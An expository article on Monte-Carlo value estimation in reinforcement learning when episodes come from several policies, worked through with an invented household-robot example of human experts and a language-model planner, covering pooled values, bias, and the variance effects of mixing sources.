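# Monte-Carlo value estimation from data gathered by several policies

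## Returns, value functions and datasets with several sources

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, Monte-Carlo value estimation predicts how well the agent will do from a given situation by averaging the outcomes of past episodes that went through it. The average estimates a policy's performance if that policy produced all the episodes. When the episodes come from several policies, some much better than others, the outcomes vary more and their average may not match the performance of any one policy.

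Datasets gathered by several policies have become common. Robot developers combine human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and periods when an operator took over the controls. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used this mix for laundry folding, box assembly and espresso making. Developers of language models add a stronger model's solutions to the attempts of the model in training, as *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) did for mathematics problems.

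### States, policies and values

At each step, an agent is in a *state*, which consists of everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, then enters a new state and receives a number called the *reward*. For a household robot clearing a kitchen table, the state would include where the dishes are and what the gripper holds, and picking up a particular cup would be an action. An *episode* is one run of the task from a starting state to its end.

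A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so in general a policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action a in state s. A person choosing the actions counts as a policy just as a program does, since the definition concerns only how often each action is chosen in each state.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

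G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

Here R_{t+1} is the reward for the action at step t, and T is the final step. Many authors discount later rewards by multiplying the second reward in the sum by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum.

Two episodes that start from the same state can have different returns, because the policy may choose differently and the world may turn out differently. The *value* of a state is the expected return,

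V_π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s],

and the *action value* fixes the first action as well:

Q_π(s, a) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s, A_t = a].

In V_π(s), the policy π chooses every action from s onwards, and in Q_π(s, a), it chooses every action after the first. The same state can therefore have different values under different policies. Averaging Q_π(s, a) over the policy's choice of first action gives V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q_π(s, a). The difference Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is the *advantage* of the action, which is how much better it is than what π achieves from s on average. Many training methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely.

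### An invented example: experts and a planner

In this invented example, whose figures are also invented, a household robot has a log of episodes from two sources. In some episodes, human experts steered the robot by remote control. In the others, it was controlled by a planner, a language model that reads a description of the scene and picks the next action. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the task is complete, and every episode ends in success, so the return is minus the number of steps needed. Amin and colleagues define the reward for their real robots in almost the same way, with −1 per step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large penalty at the end of a failed one.

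From one state s, with the table full of dirty dishes, the experts' returns average −20 with a standard deviation of 5, and the planner's average −60 with a standard deviation of 15. We treat these averages as the true values, so V_expert(s) = −20 and V_planner(s) = −60. The robot's developers want to know the planner's value because the planner will have to work in homes where no expert is at the controls.

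This makes the planner the *target policy*, the policy whose value one wants to know. A *behaviour policy* is a policy that produced some of the recorded data. The log has two, the experts and the planner, so the planner is both the target policy and a behaviour policy. Estimation is *on-policy* when the data come from the target policy and *off-policy* when they come from another policy. For the developers, the planner's episodes are on-policy data and the experts' episodes are off-policy data. For someone who wanted to know how well the experts do, the labels would be reversed.

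### Averaging returns

The *Monte-Carlo estimate* of V_π(s) is the mean of n returns that followed visits to s under π:

V̂(s) = (G⁽¹⁾ + G⁽²⁾ + … + G⁽ⁿ⁾) / n

A program need not store all these returns. It can keep a running estimate and move it part of the way towards each new return, which is the form that the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [G − V(s)]

The number η is the learning rate. Setting it to 1/n at the nth return gives the exact mean, while a constant η gives recent episodes more weight than old ones. When there are too many states to keep an average for each, as with camera images, a neural network replaces the table of averages and is trained to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the observed returns. A learned value function used to train or guide a policy is called a *critic*.

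To judge an estimate, imagine repeating the whole data collection many times and computing the estimate afresh each time. The *bias* is the gap between the average of these estimates and the true value. The *variance* is their average squared distance from their own average. The *mean squared error* is their average squared distance from the true value, and it splits exactly into the other two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

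Suppose the developers average 25 independent planner returns from s. The estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 15²/25 = 9, so it is typically off by about 3 steps. Halving that error to 1.5 steps takes four times the data, or 100 returns. In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe on-policy Monte-Carlo estimation as simple and widely used, but name this high variance as its main problem. Long episodes tend to increase the variance because each step can add randomness to the return.

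Suppose they average 25 expert returns to estimate the planner's value. The variance is 5²/25 = 1, but the bias is −20 − (−60) = 40 steps, so the mean squared error is 1,601, compared with 9 for the planner's own returns. More expert episodes would shrink the variance toward zero but leave the squared bias at 1,600. A plain average of off-policy returns converges to the value of the policy that produced them. Estimating the target policy's value from those returns requires some correction, such as importance weighting, which gives a return more weight the more likely its actions are under the target policy relative to the policy that took them.

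Off-policy data are not always worse than on-policy data. Chen and colleagues study behaviour policy search, in which the researcher designs a data-gathering policy so that the weighted returns vary less than the target policy's own returns would. The experts in the household log were trying to clear the dishes, so their episodes were not designed to reduce variance.

*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* is the main alternative to averaging complete returns, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Sutton with its formal statement in 1988. After each step, without waiting for the episode to end, it adds the reward to the discounted estimate for the next state and moves the estimate for the present state towards that sum: V(S_t) ← V(S_t) + η [R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)]. Replacing the rest of the return with the critic's own prediction is called *bootstrapping*. If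 the critic predicts −60 at s and, one step later, after a good first grasp, predicts −45, the new target for s is −1 − 45 = −46, and the estimate for s rises immediately. The target may be biased, because the prediction for the next state may be wrong, but it has lower variance than a complete return because it leaves out the chance events of all the later steps, as *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The choice between complete returns and bootstrapping is independent of the choice between on-policy and off-policy data, and *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies evaluation methods by both choices.

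### Three ways of mixing sources

A dataset can contain a fixed number of whole episodes from each source, whole episodes each from a randomly drawn source, or episodes in which control switches between sources. These differences affect both what the average return estimates and how precisely.

When the number of episodes from each source is fixed, the designer of the dataset decides the shares in advance. A household log of 100 episodes might hold exactly 50 from the experts and 50 from the planner. For every mathematics problem, Yan and colleagues use seven solutions from the model in training and one from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and the training method compares the reward of each solution with the average of all eight. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each source is a stratum. The shares are fixed only at the start of the episodes, however. If the experts and the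 planner reach some later state at different rates, the mix of returns from that state will differ from the mix in the whole log.

With a random draw, a coin toss before each episode could decide who steers the robot. The expected numbers are again 50 and 50, but the number of expert episodes would vary, falling between 40 and 60 in about 96% of such logs. If the shares stay constant as the log grows, the plain average of all returns from a starting state converges to the same pooled value Vbar(s) under either design, but its precision may differ. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) stress the distinction for this reason in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*. They study datasets of fixed size from several behaviour policies and point out that the same estimator can have a different variance there than under a random draw, so results for one design do not automatically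 apply to the other.

Their main setting has a single decision per episode, so drawing a source at random is equivalent to following one blended policy, whose probability for each action is the average of the sources' probabilities. In longer episodes, this equivalence fails if the blended policy draws a new source at every step. Drawing once per episode produces some runs that look like an expert's and some that look like the planner's, whereas drawing at every step would switch repeatedly between the experts and the planner within a run, and the resulting number of steps could be quite unlike either's.

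Changes of control within an episode raise a different difficulty. Suppose the planner works for 30 steps and gets stuck, and an expert takes over and finishes in 12. The return from the start is −42, which is not a sample of either the planner's value or the experts', since each controlled the robot for only part of the episode. The return from the takeover, −12, does come from an expert alone, but it starts from a state the planner had reached. Yang and colleagues describe robot data of this sort, in which different segments of one attempt come from different versions of the policy or from a human operator. They note that the average behaviour in such data need not correspond to any single policy that one could run.

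Takeovers also do not happen at random moments. In Amin and colleagues' work, operators stepped in mostly to correct large mistakes. In the household example, an expert who steps in whenever the planner is badly stuck would prevent the planner from finishing its longest runs. The planner episodes without a takeover would then be the easier ones, and their average would overstate the planner's performance.

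In language-model training, the hand-over usually runs in the other direction, from expert to model. *MOER* (2026) and *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) both distinguish methods that add complete expert solutions to the model's own attempts from methods that give the model the opening of an expert solution and let it write the rest. With the second kind, the model takes every action after the hand-over, so the return from that point on is an on-policy sample of the model's value given that opening. This return does not sample the model's value from the bare problem, which the model may be far less likely to solve without help.

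Some training schemes choose at random whether a second policy takes over partway through an episode. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), the model in training gets the beginning of another model's solution to each problem with probability 0.2, and otherwise starts from the question alone. The household log is simpler because a single source produces each episode from beginning to end, so every return from s is either an expert's or the planner's.

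## What the pooled average estimates

If the household log holds 50 expert episodes and 50 planner episodes from the state s, and the expected return is −20 for the expert and −60 for the planner, the average of all 100 returns is about −40. With more episodes in the same proportions, the average would converge to −40 rather than to either policy's expected return.

The two sources have equal weight at s because every episode passes through s exactly once. At a later state, each source's weight depends on how often its episodes reach that state.

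### The limit of a least-squares fit

Let w_i be the share of episodes that come from source i, and let d_i(s) be the average number of visits to s in one of its episodes. V_i(s) is the value of s under source i. In a large log, a critic's loss (its squared error on the pooled returns) is proportional to

L(V) = Σ_s Σ_i w_i d_i(s) E_i[(G − V(s))² | s]

A table of values has a separate entry for each state, so the best entry for s depends only on the returns from s. Differentiating the loss with respect to V(s) and setting the result to zero gives

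Σ_i w_i d_i(s) [V_i(s) − V(s)] = 0,

and the solution is the pooled value:

Vbar(s) = Σ_i w_i d_i(s) V_i(s) / Σ_j w_j d_j(s)

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derived this formula for a training method that reuses episodes from earlier versions of a policy. In the derivation, d_i(s) uses the discount factor γ to give later visits less weight. Their program sampled states uniformly from the stored data, which makes d_i(s) a plain count of visits, as it is here.

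The fraction w_i d_i(s) / Σ_j w_j d_j(s) is source i's share of all recorded visits to s, which can differ greatly from its share of the episodes. Suppose the experts and the planner each supplied half of the episodes in the household log, and the experts topple a stack of plates in one episode out of ten while the planner does so in nine out of ten. The log then contains about 5 expert visits and 45 planner visits to the state with the toppled stack, so the planner has 90% of the weight in this state. If the experts need 10 more steps from there and the planner needs 50, the pooled value is (5 × −10 + 45 × −50)/50 = −46.

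Repeated visits also shift the weights, because each visit adds a return to the average. If the planner keeps picking up a cup and putting it back in the same place, it may pass through one state three times in an episode. If the experts pass through that state once per episode and contribute the same number of episodes, the planner's returns would have three quarters of the weight there.

The formula is exact for a table. In a neural network, all states share the same parameters, so returns from similar states also affect the prediction at s. Amin and colleagues use a network that predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of return and take the mean as the value. Trained on the household log, such a network would ideally predict one peak near −20 and another near −60, but the mean would still be about −40. Their critic is first trained only on human demonstrations. The formula implies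 that as the robot's own attempts enter the data, the critic's predictions move towards a weighted combination of both sets of returns.

### An example with two states

Another invented log shows that Vbar need not be the value of any *state-based policy*, one that chooses actions by the current state alone. A successful episode has a return of 1 and a failed one 0, without discounting. Every action in state s leads to state s′, where the agent has to lift a stack of plates. The experts lift it from the bottom, which works, and the planner lifts it from the top, which fails. Some planner episodes reach s′ from a different state, u.

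| Episodes | Source | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | experts | s → s′ | 1 |
| 100 | planner | s → s′ | 0 |
| 200 | planner | u → s′ | 0 |

Of the 200 episodes through s, 100 succeeded, so the Monte-Carlo estimate is V(s) = 0.5. All 400 episodes passed through s′ and 100 succeeded, so V(s′) = 0.25. The formula gives the same numbers, with w = 1/4 for the experts and w = 3/4 for the planner. The experts visit s once per episode and the planner visits it in a third of its episodes, so each source has half of the weight at s. At s′, the experts have a quarter of the weight. At both states, the true value is 1 for the experts and 0 for the planner.

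No state-based policy has a value of 0.5 at s and 0.25 at s′. Every action in s leads to s′ without a reward on the way, so a state-based policy must have the same value at both states. The pooled values differ because the experts generated half of the episodes that reach s′ from s, while the planner generated all of those that reach it from u. The route therefore gives information about whether an expert or the planner is in control, but the state s′ does not include the route.

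Temporal-difference learning gives a different answer on the same data. At s′, the final reward averages 0.25, so V(s′) = 0.25. At s, the target is the reward of 0 plus the estimate for s′, so V(s) is also 0.25, and so is V(u). Pavse, Durugkar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* that TD learning, run repeatedly over a fixed batch of data, converges to the exact value of the policy whose action probabilities equal the action frequencies in the batch, in an environment whose transition probabilities also equal the frequencies in the batch. In this log, a quarter of the lifts at s′ are from the bottom, so that policy succeeds a quarter of the time.

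Pavse and colleagues considered data from a single policy, where an action with probability one half might by chance appear twice as often as the alternative. That error shrinks as the batch grows. Their limit depends only on the recorded transitions, so it also applies to a pooled log if the updates use no importance weights. But adding more data to the pooled log in the same proportions would leave the estimates at 0.25.

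Neither method is more accurate in general. At s, the TD estimate is off by 0.25 from the planner's value and by 0.75 from the experts' value, while the Monte-Carlo estimate is off by 0.5 from both. Without the 200 episodes through u, both methods would give 0.5 at both states, which is the value of a state-based policy that half the time lifts the stack from the bottom.

### Why equal visit frequencies do not give equal values

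The log came from a *mixture* of policies, with one source in control of each whole episode. A mixture is not a state-based policy, because its action at s′ depends on which source is in control. Yet there is always a state-based policy that visits every state, and takes every action there, as often as the mixture does. *Blending* the sources in each state produces this policy:

μ(a|s) = Σ_i w_i d_i(s) π_i(a|s) / Σ_j w_j d_j(s)

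The weights are the same visit shares as in Vbar. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that μ is easy to obtain in practice by training a policy to imitate all the recorded actions, regardless of their source.

The general result covers any policy that uses more than the current state, and *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves it. Mathematicians call the expected number of visits the *occupancy measure*. In *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) note that textbooks had reported the equivalence for decades, but only for states and actions that can be listed one by one. They extend it to continuous states, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and show that it can fail when the expected number of visits is infinite.

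Equal visit frequencies imply equal overall performance, because the expected return of an episode is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of how often each pair occurs multiplied by its average reward. In the example, the mixture succeeds in 100 of 400 episodes. In 400 episodes, half from s and half from u, the blended policy would also reach s′ 400 times, lift from the bottom about 100 times and succeed about 100 times.

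All 100 successes in the log began at s, but under the blended policy about 50 would begin at s and 50 at u, because the policy acts the same way at s′ whichever route led there. The blended policy's value is therefore 0.25 at both s and u, while the log averages are 0.5 at s and 0 at u. The averages over the starting states still agree. The values at s and u differ because a state's value depends on what follows it within the same episode, which can change even when each state and action occurs equally often.

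Ghugare and colleagues prove the same point with an example in which the paths of two sources meet at state 3. One source goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and the other goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. No logged episode goes from state 2 to state 4, however large the log, but the blended policy reaches state 4 half of the time when it starts from state 2. If reaching state 4 earned a reward of 1, the pooled values would be 1 at state 1 and 0 at state 2, while the blended policy's value would be 0.5 at both.

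Researchers call combining parts of different episodes in this way *stitching*. Ghugare and colleagues tested it in mazes, using a method that imitates the recorded actions leading to a given goal. The method mostly failed to connect starting points and goals that had never appeared in the same episode. Ten times more data helped little, and a larger network did not help.

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about learning from complete returns. They trained agents to move boxes on a grid and tested them on combinations of starts and goals absent from training. Agents with Monte-Carlo critics could do some of this stitching. TD learning did slightly better, but the gap was much smaller than the one between small and large critics.

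Bortkiewicz and colleagues also argue that, outside small tabular problems, recorded paths almost never pass through exactly the same state. A camera image of the plates at s′ would differ slightly between episodes, so a network would have to treat similar images as one state before either calculation above applied. A network trained on complete returns might therefore predict a value between 0.25 and 0.5 at s. The box experiments support this only indirectly, since they measured whether agents completed tasks, and the agents gathered their own data instead of learning from a fixed log collected from several sources.

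### When the pooled value is the quantity wanted

The average can have low variance, and so estimate Vbar(s) precisely, even when Vbar(s) is not the value worth estimating. With 10,000 household episodes, half from each source, the average would typically be within about a tenth of a step of −40. The developers want to know the planner's value, which is 20 steps away from −40.

The pooled value also depends on the share of episodes that comes from each source. With 90 expert episodes and 10 planner episodes, it would be −24 at the starting state, even though neither source performed any better or worse.

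This dependence on the log is sometimes appropriate. Suppose a cleaning service will keep assigning experts and the planner to homes in equal numbers, and wants to predict how long a job will take. At the start of a job, the expected return is −40. Partway through, the best prediction for someone who can see the table but doesn't know who is in control is Vbar for the current state, which has the smallest average squared error of any prediction based on the state alone.

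Another use is to measure improvement over the data as a whole. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π over the whole task. Peng and colleagues look for a new policy with a large value of

J(π) − Σ_i w_i J(π_i),

which is its advantage over the average episode in the data. Against the evenly divided household log, a new policy that averaged −35 would be an improvement of 5 steps, even though it would be 15 steps worse than the experts.

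In advantage-weighted regression, the sources are earlier versions of the policy in training, whose episodes stay in a store called a *replay buffer*. Peng and colleagues start from a known identity: J(π) − J(π_i) equals the sum of source i's advantages over the states that π visits and the actions it takes there. They average this identity over the sources. Since nobody has yet observed which states the new policy will visit, they substitute the states that the sources visited. The substitution is reasonable only while the new policy acts much like the data, so they also limit how far it may depart from the blended policy μ. The best policy under this limit is

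π*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp([Qbar(s, a) − Vbar(s)] / β)

Here Qbar(s, a) is the average of the sources' action values, with the same weights as in Vbar(s), and β controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. Vbar(s) is therefore the baseline the objective requires, and a single regression on the pooled returns estimates it directly. Peng and colleagues considered fitting one value function per source, but expected poor estimates when each source had little data.

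Qbar(s, a) is harder to obtain, because it requires running every source from the same state after the same action. Peng and colleagues replace it with the one return the buffer contains for that state and action, and acknowledge that this introduces a bias. Averaging the exponentials of different values gives a larger result than taking the exponential of their average. With β = 1, for example, advantages of +1 and −1 average to zero, which gives a weight of 1, but their separate weights average about 1.54. The recorded return also comes from a source that chose the action, while Qbar includes sources that would rarely choose it. Peng and colleagues nevertheless found the method effective on simulated walking and acrobatics tasks.

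Removing the baseline clearly reduced performance in the experiments. This favours a pooled baseline over none, but the experiments did not compare it with a separate baseline for each source. Most of them also used partly bootstrapped returns, so the critic did not estimate Vbar exactly. Plain Monte-Carlo returns worked somewhat less well. Across buffer sizes from 5,000 to 500,000 steps, large buffers made training more stable but could slow it down, since they kept the new policy close to old data for longer.

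Amin and colleagues also use the pooled value as a standard for improvement. They label each recorded action by whether its advantage is high enough, train the robot's policy on all the data with these labels as an extra input, and then give it the favourable label when it selects actions. They report that this critic is simple and highly reliable, though less optimal than one that estimates action values off-policy. In theory, they show, the new policy is at least as good as a reference policy, provided that the advantages come from the reference policy's own values. This condition may fail when the data come from several sources. In the plate example, the blended policy has a value of 0.25 at s, whereas regression on complete returns gives 0.5.

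The same distinction matters for the criticism by Yang and colleagues, who describe the actions in a mixed buffer as coming from an implicit "data policy". They write both a fit to complete returns and a fit that bootstraps from the next recorded action as values of this policy. On the plate log, both fits would average 0.5 at s, while the blended policy's value there is 0.25. The second fit reaches 0.5 because half of the recorded moves from s are followed by a lift from the bottom, which has an action value of 1, and half by a lift from the top, which has an action value of 0.

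But their main objection applies to both fits, because they want the value of the robot's current policy. If that policy has learned a way to recover from a mistake that no recorded episode shows, pooled returns will understate how useful the recovery is. If human operators produced many of the good outcomes, pooled returns can overestimate the value of actions the robot cannot carry out reliably. Yang and colleagues therefore bootstrap from actions the current policy would choose.

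## Where the extra variance comes from, and when pooling lowers it

Returns from the same state differ in a pooled log because each source's own returns vary and because some sources do better on average than others. The law of total variance separates these two contributions and shows that pooling often raises the variance but can also lower it.

### The law of total variance

Let ρ_i be source i's share of the recorded visits to s, which is also its weight in the pooled value, and let σ_i² be the variance of its returns from s. For a return picked at random from the log,

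Var(G | s) = Σ_i ρ_i σ_i² + Σ_i ρ_i [V_i(s) − Vbar(s)]²

The first sum is the *within-policy variance*, the average spread of each source's own returns. The second is the *between-policy variance*, the spread of the sources' values around the pooled value.

To prove this, let I be the source of the return and write

G − Vbar(s) = [G − V_I(s)] + [V_I(s) − Vbar(s)].

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The squares average to the two sums above. The product averages to zero because, for any one source, the second bracket is constant while the first averages to zero.

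In the household log, the returns from s have a standard deviation of 5 steps for the experts and 15 for the planner. With equal shares, the within-policy variance is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. The sources' values, −20 and −60, each lie 20 steps from the pooled value, so the between-policy variance is 20² = 400. The total variance is 525, which gives a standard deviation of about 22.9 steps, larger than either source's alone.

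The between-policy variance is never negative, so the pooled variance is at least the average of the sources' variances. It can still be smaller than the target policy's variance. With 90 expert episodes and 10 planner episodes, the within-policy variance is 45 and the between-policy variance is 144. The pooled variance is their sum, 189, which is below the planner's 225 because most of the returns come from the experts, whose returns vary less. In this example, the pooled variance is lower than the planner's whenever the experts supply more than 87.5% of the episodes.

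The same identity holds for groups of episodes from a single policy. In *Stratified GRPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a language model to answer questions with a search engine, and group its attempts at each question by features such as the number of searches. They compare subtracting the average reward of all attempts from each reward with subtracting the average of the attempt's own group. The first method gives a higher variance than the second by exactly the between-group variance, which is zero only if all the groups have the same average. Some of the planner's within-policy variance might also come from differences between groups, for example if it sometimes stacks the plates before carrying them and sometimes carries them one by one.

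### Random and fixed numbers of episodes

Suppose the developers average 100 returns from s. If a coin toss picks the source of each episode, every return is an independent draw with a variance of 525, and the mean has a variance of 525/100 = 5.25. If the log contains exactly 50 episodes from each source, the mean is half the experts' average plus half the planner's, and its variance is

(1/4)(25/50) + (1/4)(225/50) = 1.25.

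This is the within-policy variance divided by 100. The between-policy variance makes no contribution.

With coin tosses, the number of expert episodes has a standard deviation of 5. Replacing a planner episode with an expert one raises the mean by about 40/100 = 0.4 steps, so the varying mix moves the mean by about 5 × 0.4 = 2 steps. This adds a variance of 4, which is the whole difference between 5.25 and 1.25. Fixing the number of episodes from each policy removes this variance, but the individual returns are as spread out as before. The usual standard error formula would therefore give 22.9/√100 = 2.3 steps for the fixed log, about twice the true figure of 1.1.

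Botev and Ridder, in *Variance Reduction*, show that in stratified sampling only the within-group variance remains if each group's number of samples is proportional to its share. Making each number proportional to the group's share times its standard deviation minimizes the variance. For the pooled value, this means 25 expert and 75 planner episodes. The developers would then have to average each source separately and weight the two averages equally, since a plain average of these 100 returns would converge to −50. The variance would fall from 1.25 to 1.

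Research on *multiple importance sampling*, which combines weighted samples from several distributions, also compares these designs. *Variance Analysis of Multiple Importance Sampling Schemes* (Mukerjee and Elvira, 2022) gives variance formulas for random and fixed selection of the sources. A plain average is the special case in which the target is the mixture itself, so every weight is 1. The two formulas then differ by the between-policy variance divided by the number of returns. The paper also shows that the order of the sources doesn't affect the variance if the number of samples from each is fixed, so the developers could shuffle 50 expert slots and 50 planner slots without losing precision.

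*Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling* (2019) describes fixed selection as a form of Rao–Blackwellisation, which reduces variance by averaging out some of the randomness. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) recommends fixed selection as the best way to sample from several distributions, including when they supply unequal shares of the samples.

Fixing the number of episodes from each source lowers the variance less at later states, because the number of visits from each source still varies. The state with the toppled stack of plates, for example, gets about 5 expert visits and 45 planner visits. With values of −10 and −50 there, the between-policy variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 40² = 144. The changing mix of visits adds about 2.4 to the variance of the average at that state when each source supplies 50 episodes, compared with about 2.9 if a coin toss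 had picked the source of each episode.

### Precision and error for the planner's value

These variances measure error around the pooled value. As an estimate of the planner's value, the pooled mean also has a squared bias of 20² = 400. With fixed numbers of episodes from each policy, its mean squared error is 400 + 1.25 = 401.25. The mean of the 50 planner episodes alone has no bias and a variance of 225/50 = 4.5. Adding the 50 expert episodes reduces the variance from 4.5 to 1.25 but increases the typical error from about 2 steps to about 20.

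Pooling could reduce the error if the two values were close. With 50 returns from each source and the same standard deviations, they would have to be less than 3.6 steps apart. With only 5 returns from each, pooling would help for gaps of up to 11.4 steps, because the planner's own average would be much less precise.

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) shows the same effect of sample size when the additional data come from a simulator. It estimates action values in the real environment from complete returns and compares the estimates with averages of 10 test runs from each state-action pair. A mix with a high ratio of simulated data, 0.8, reduced the error when real data were scarce, but as real data accumulated, its error levelled off above that of an estimate from real data alone. A ratio of 0.2 gave about the same error as real data alone throughout.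 The trade of variance for bias is the same as with the experts and the planner, although they differ in which actions they choose, while a simulator differs from reality in how the world responds to actions.

### Success or failure as the return

Many robot tasks record only whether an attempt succeeded. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on such outcomes, from both good and bad attempts, to predict the probability of success partway through an attempt. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the value of a state is its success probability p, and the variance of the return is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5.

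Suppose the experts succeed from s in 90% of episodes and the planner in 40%. Their variances are 0.09 and 0.24, which average 0.165. If each source supplies half the episodes, the pooled success rate is 0.65. Each source's rate differs from this by 0.25, so the between-policy variance is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the total variance is 0.2275. This is higher than the average of the two sources' variances but lower than the planner's own variance of 0.24.

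Pooling lowers the variance here because a success rate of 0.65 is further from one half than a rate of 0.4. In this example, the pooled variance is lower than the planner's whenever the experts supply more than 40% of the episodes. If they supplied 20%, the pooled success rate would be exactly 0.5 and the variance would rise to 0.25. The pooled rate of 0.65 still overstates the planner's success rate by 25 percentage points.

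### When control changes hands within an episode

If an expert takes over partway through an episode, the return also depends on when the takeover happens. Suppose that clearing the table takes 60 units of work, and that the planner completes one unit per step and an expert three, with no other randomness. The planner alone then needs 60 steps and an expert alone needs 20. If the planner works for T steps and an expert does the rest, the episode takes

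T + (60 − T)/3 = 20 + 2T/3 steps,

and the variance of the return is (4/9) Var(T).

A takeover after exactly 30 steps gives a return of −40 every time, so the variance is zero. If the takeover is equally likely after 15 or 45 steps, the returns are −30 and −50, and the variance is 100. If it is equally likely after 0 or 60 steps, one source controls each whole episode and the variance is 400. The average return is −40 in all three cases.

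Takeovers can also reduce the variance if they prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose the planner normally needs 55 steps, but in one run out of ten it gets stuck and needs 105. This gives the mean of 60 steps and standard deviation of 15 from the running example. If an expert takes over in the bad runs so that they finish in 65 steps, the variance falls from 225 to 9 and the average return rises from −60 to −56.

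Takeovers can add between-policy variance, depending on what triggers them. *Q-OIL* (2026) models a person who watches a robot and takes over with a probability that depends on the recent history of states and actions. Two attempts may reach the same state with different chances of a takeover, so the returns from that state vary with history that is not part of the state.

By contrast, *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger that depends only on the current state. In its simulations of walking robots, a recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. While the region and both controllers stay the same, the controllers together form one state-based policy. Complete returns from a given state all sample that policy's value, so there is no between-policy variance. However, *SafeExplorer* enlarges the safe region during training, so pooling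 returns from different stages would reintroduce that variance.

The outcome of a recovery may also be uncertain. On the simulated robot Ant, 8.7% of Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery interventions ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on another simulated robot, HalfCheetah. Human operators can also act differently just after taking over. *ROVE* (2026) lists these short adjustment periods among the behaviours that lower the average return in its robot data. Returns from one state may therefore depend on how recently the operator took control.

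### Action choice and the environment

Within one policy, each step adds variance in two ways. The planner may grasp a plate by its edge or by its centre, and after either choice the plate may or may not slip. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, separates these effects by applying the law of total variance twice, first to the action and then to the next state. For source i, without discounting, the result is

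Var_i(G_t | s) = Var_a[Q_i(s, a)] + E_a[Var(R_{t+1} + V_i(S_{t+1}) | s, a)] + E[Var_i(G_{t+1} | S_{t+1})].

The first term is the variance from the choice of action, the second is the variance from the environment's response, and the third is the variance from later steps. Splitting the third term in the same way at every later step gives the total variance as a sum of action terms and environment terms.

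When a language model writes out its reasoning, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The state and action fully determine the next state, so the environment part of the variance is zero and all the variance comes from the choice of tokens. Li shows that this variance can be concentrated at a few states. If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, and their values differ by Δ, the choice adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance. The same formula applies to the random choice of a source at the start of an episode. If two sources are equally likely and their values differ by 40 steps, the choice adds 0.25 × 40² = 400.

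The source's effect on the return comes from its actions. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove that the return of any episode, whichever policy produced it, can be written as

G = V_π(s) + (sum of the actions' advantages) + (sum of the environment's contributions),

where π is any reference policy and the advantages are those under π. The environment's contribution at each step is the difference between the value of the state that actually followed and the average value of the states that could have followed.

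These contributions average to zero under every source, so a difference between two sources' values must come from the actions. With the planner as the reference, the advantages in an expert episode add up to 40 steps on average, which is the whole gap between −20 and −60. The between-policy variance is therefore part of the variance due to action choice. This holds only if both sources act in the same environment. If the experts mostly worked in homes with sturdier plates and the state did not record this, part of the gap would come from the plates.

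Mixing whole episodes enlarges the action part of the variance because the same source chooses every action in an episode. In the simplified kitchen with 60 units of work, a policy that tossed a coin before every step to choose between the expert and the planner would complete two units per step on average and finish in about 30 steps. An expert's step does three units, which would take this policy 1.5 steps on average, so its advantage is 0.5. A planner's step does one unit, so its advantage is −0.5.

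These advantages largely cancel with a coin toss at every step, leaving a variance of only about 30 × 0.5² = 7.5, but they add up when each episode has one source. An expert episode has 20 steps with a total advantage of 10, so its return is −30 + 10 = −20. A planner episode has 60 steps with a total advantage of −30, so its return is −60. The variance is then 400. Li's step-by-step sum therefore applies to each source separately, but applying it to the pooled log with the coin-tossing policy's action probabilities would miss most of the variance.

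### Conditions for higher or lower variance

The formulas above give exact conditions for two sources. Let the target policy have n_T returns with variance σ_T², and let the other source have n_O returns with variance σ_O². Let Δ be the gap between the two sources' values, and let q = n_O/(n_T + n_O) be the other source's share of the returns. If the source of each return is chosen independently at random, n_T and n_O are the expected numbers of returns.

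The table compares pooling with using only the target policy's returns. The examples use 50 returns from the planner, which is the target, and 50 from the experts.

| Quantity | Pooling lowers it when | Number of steps: planner alone, pooled | Success or failure: planner alone, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one return | σ_O² + (1 − q)Δ² < σ_T² | 225, 525 | 0.24, 0.2275 |
| Variance of the mean, fixed numbers | σ_O² < σ_T²(2 + n_O/n_T) | 4.5, 1.25 | 0.0048, 0.0017 |
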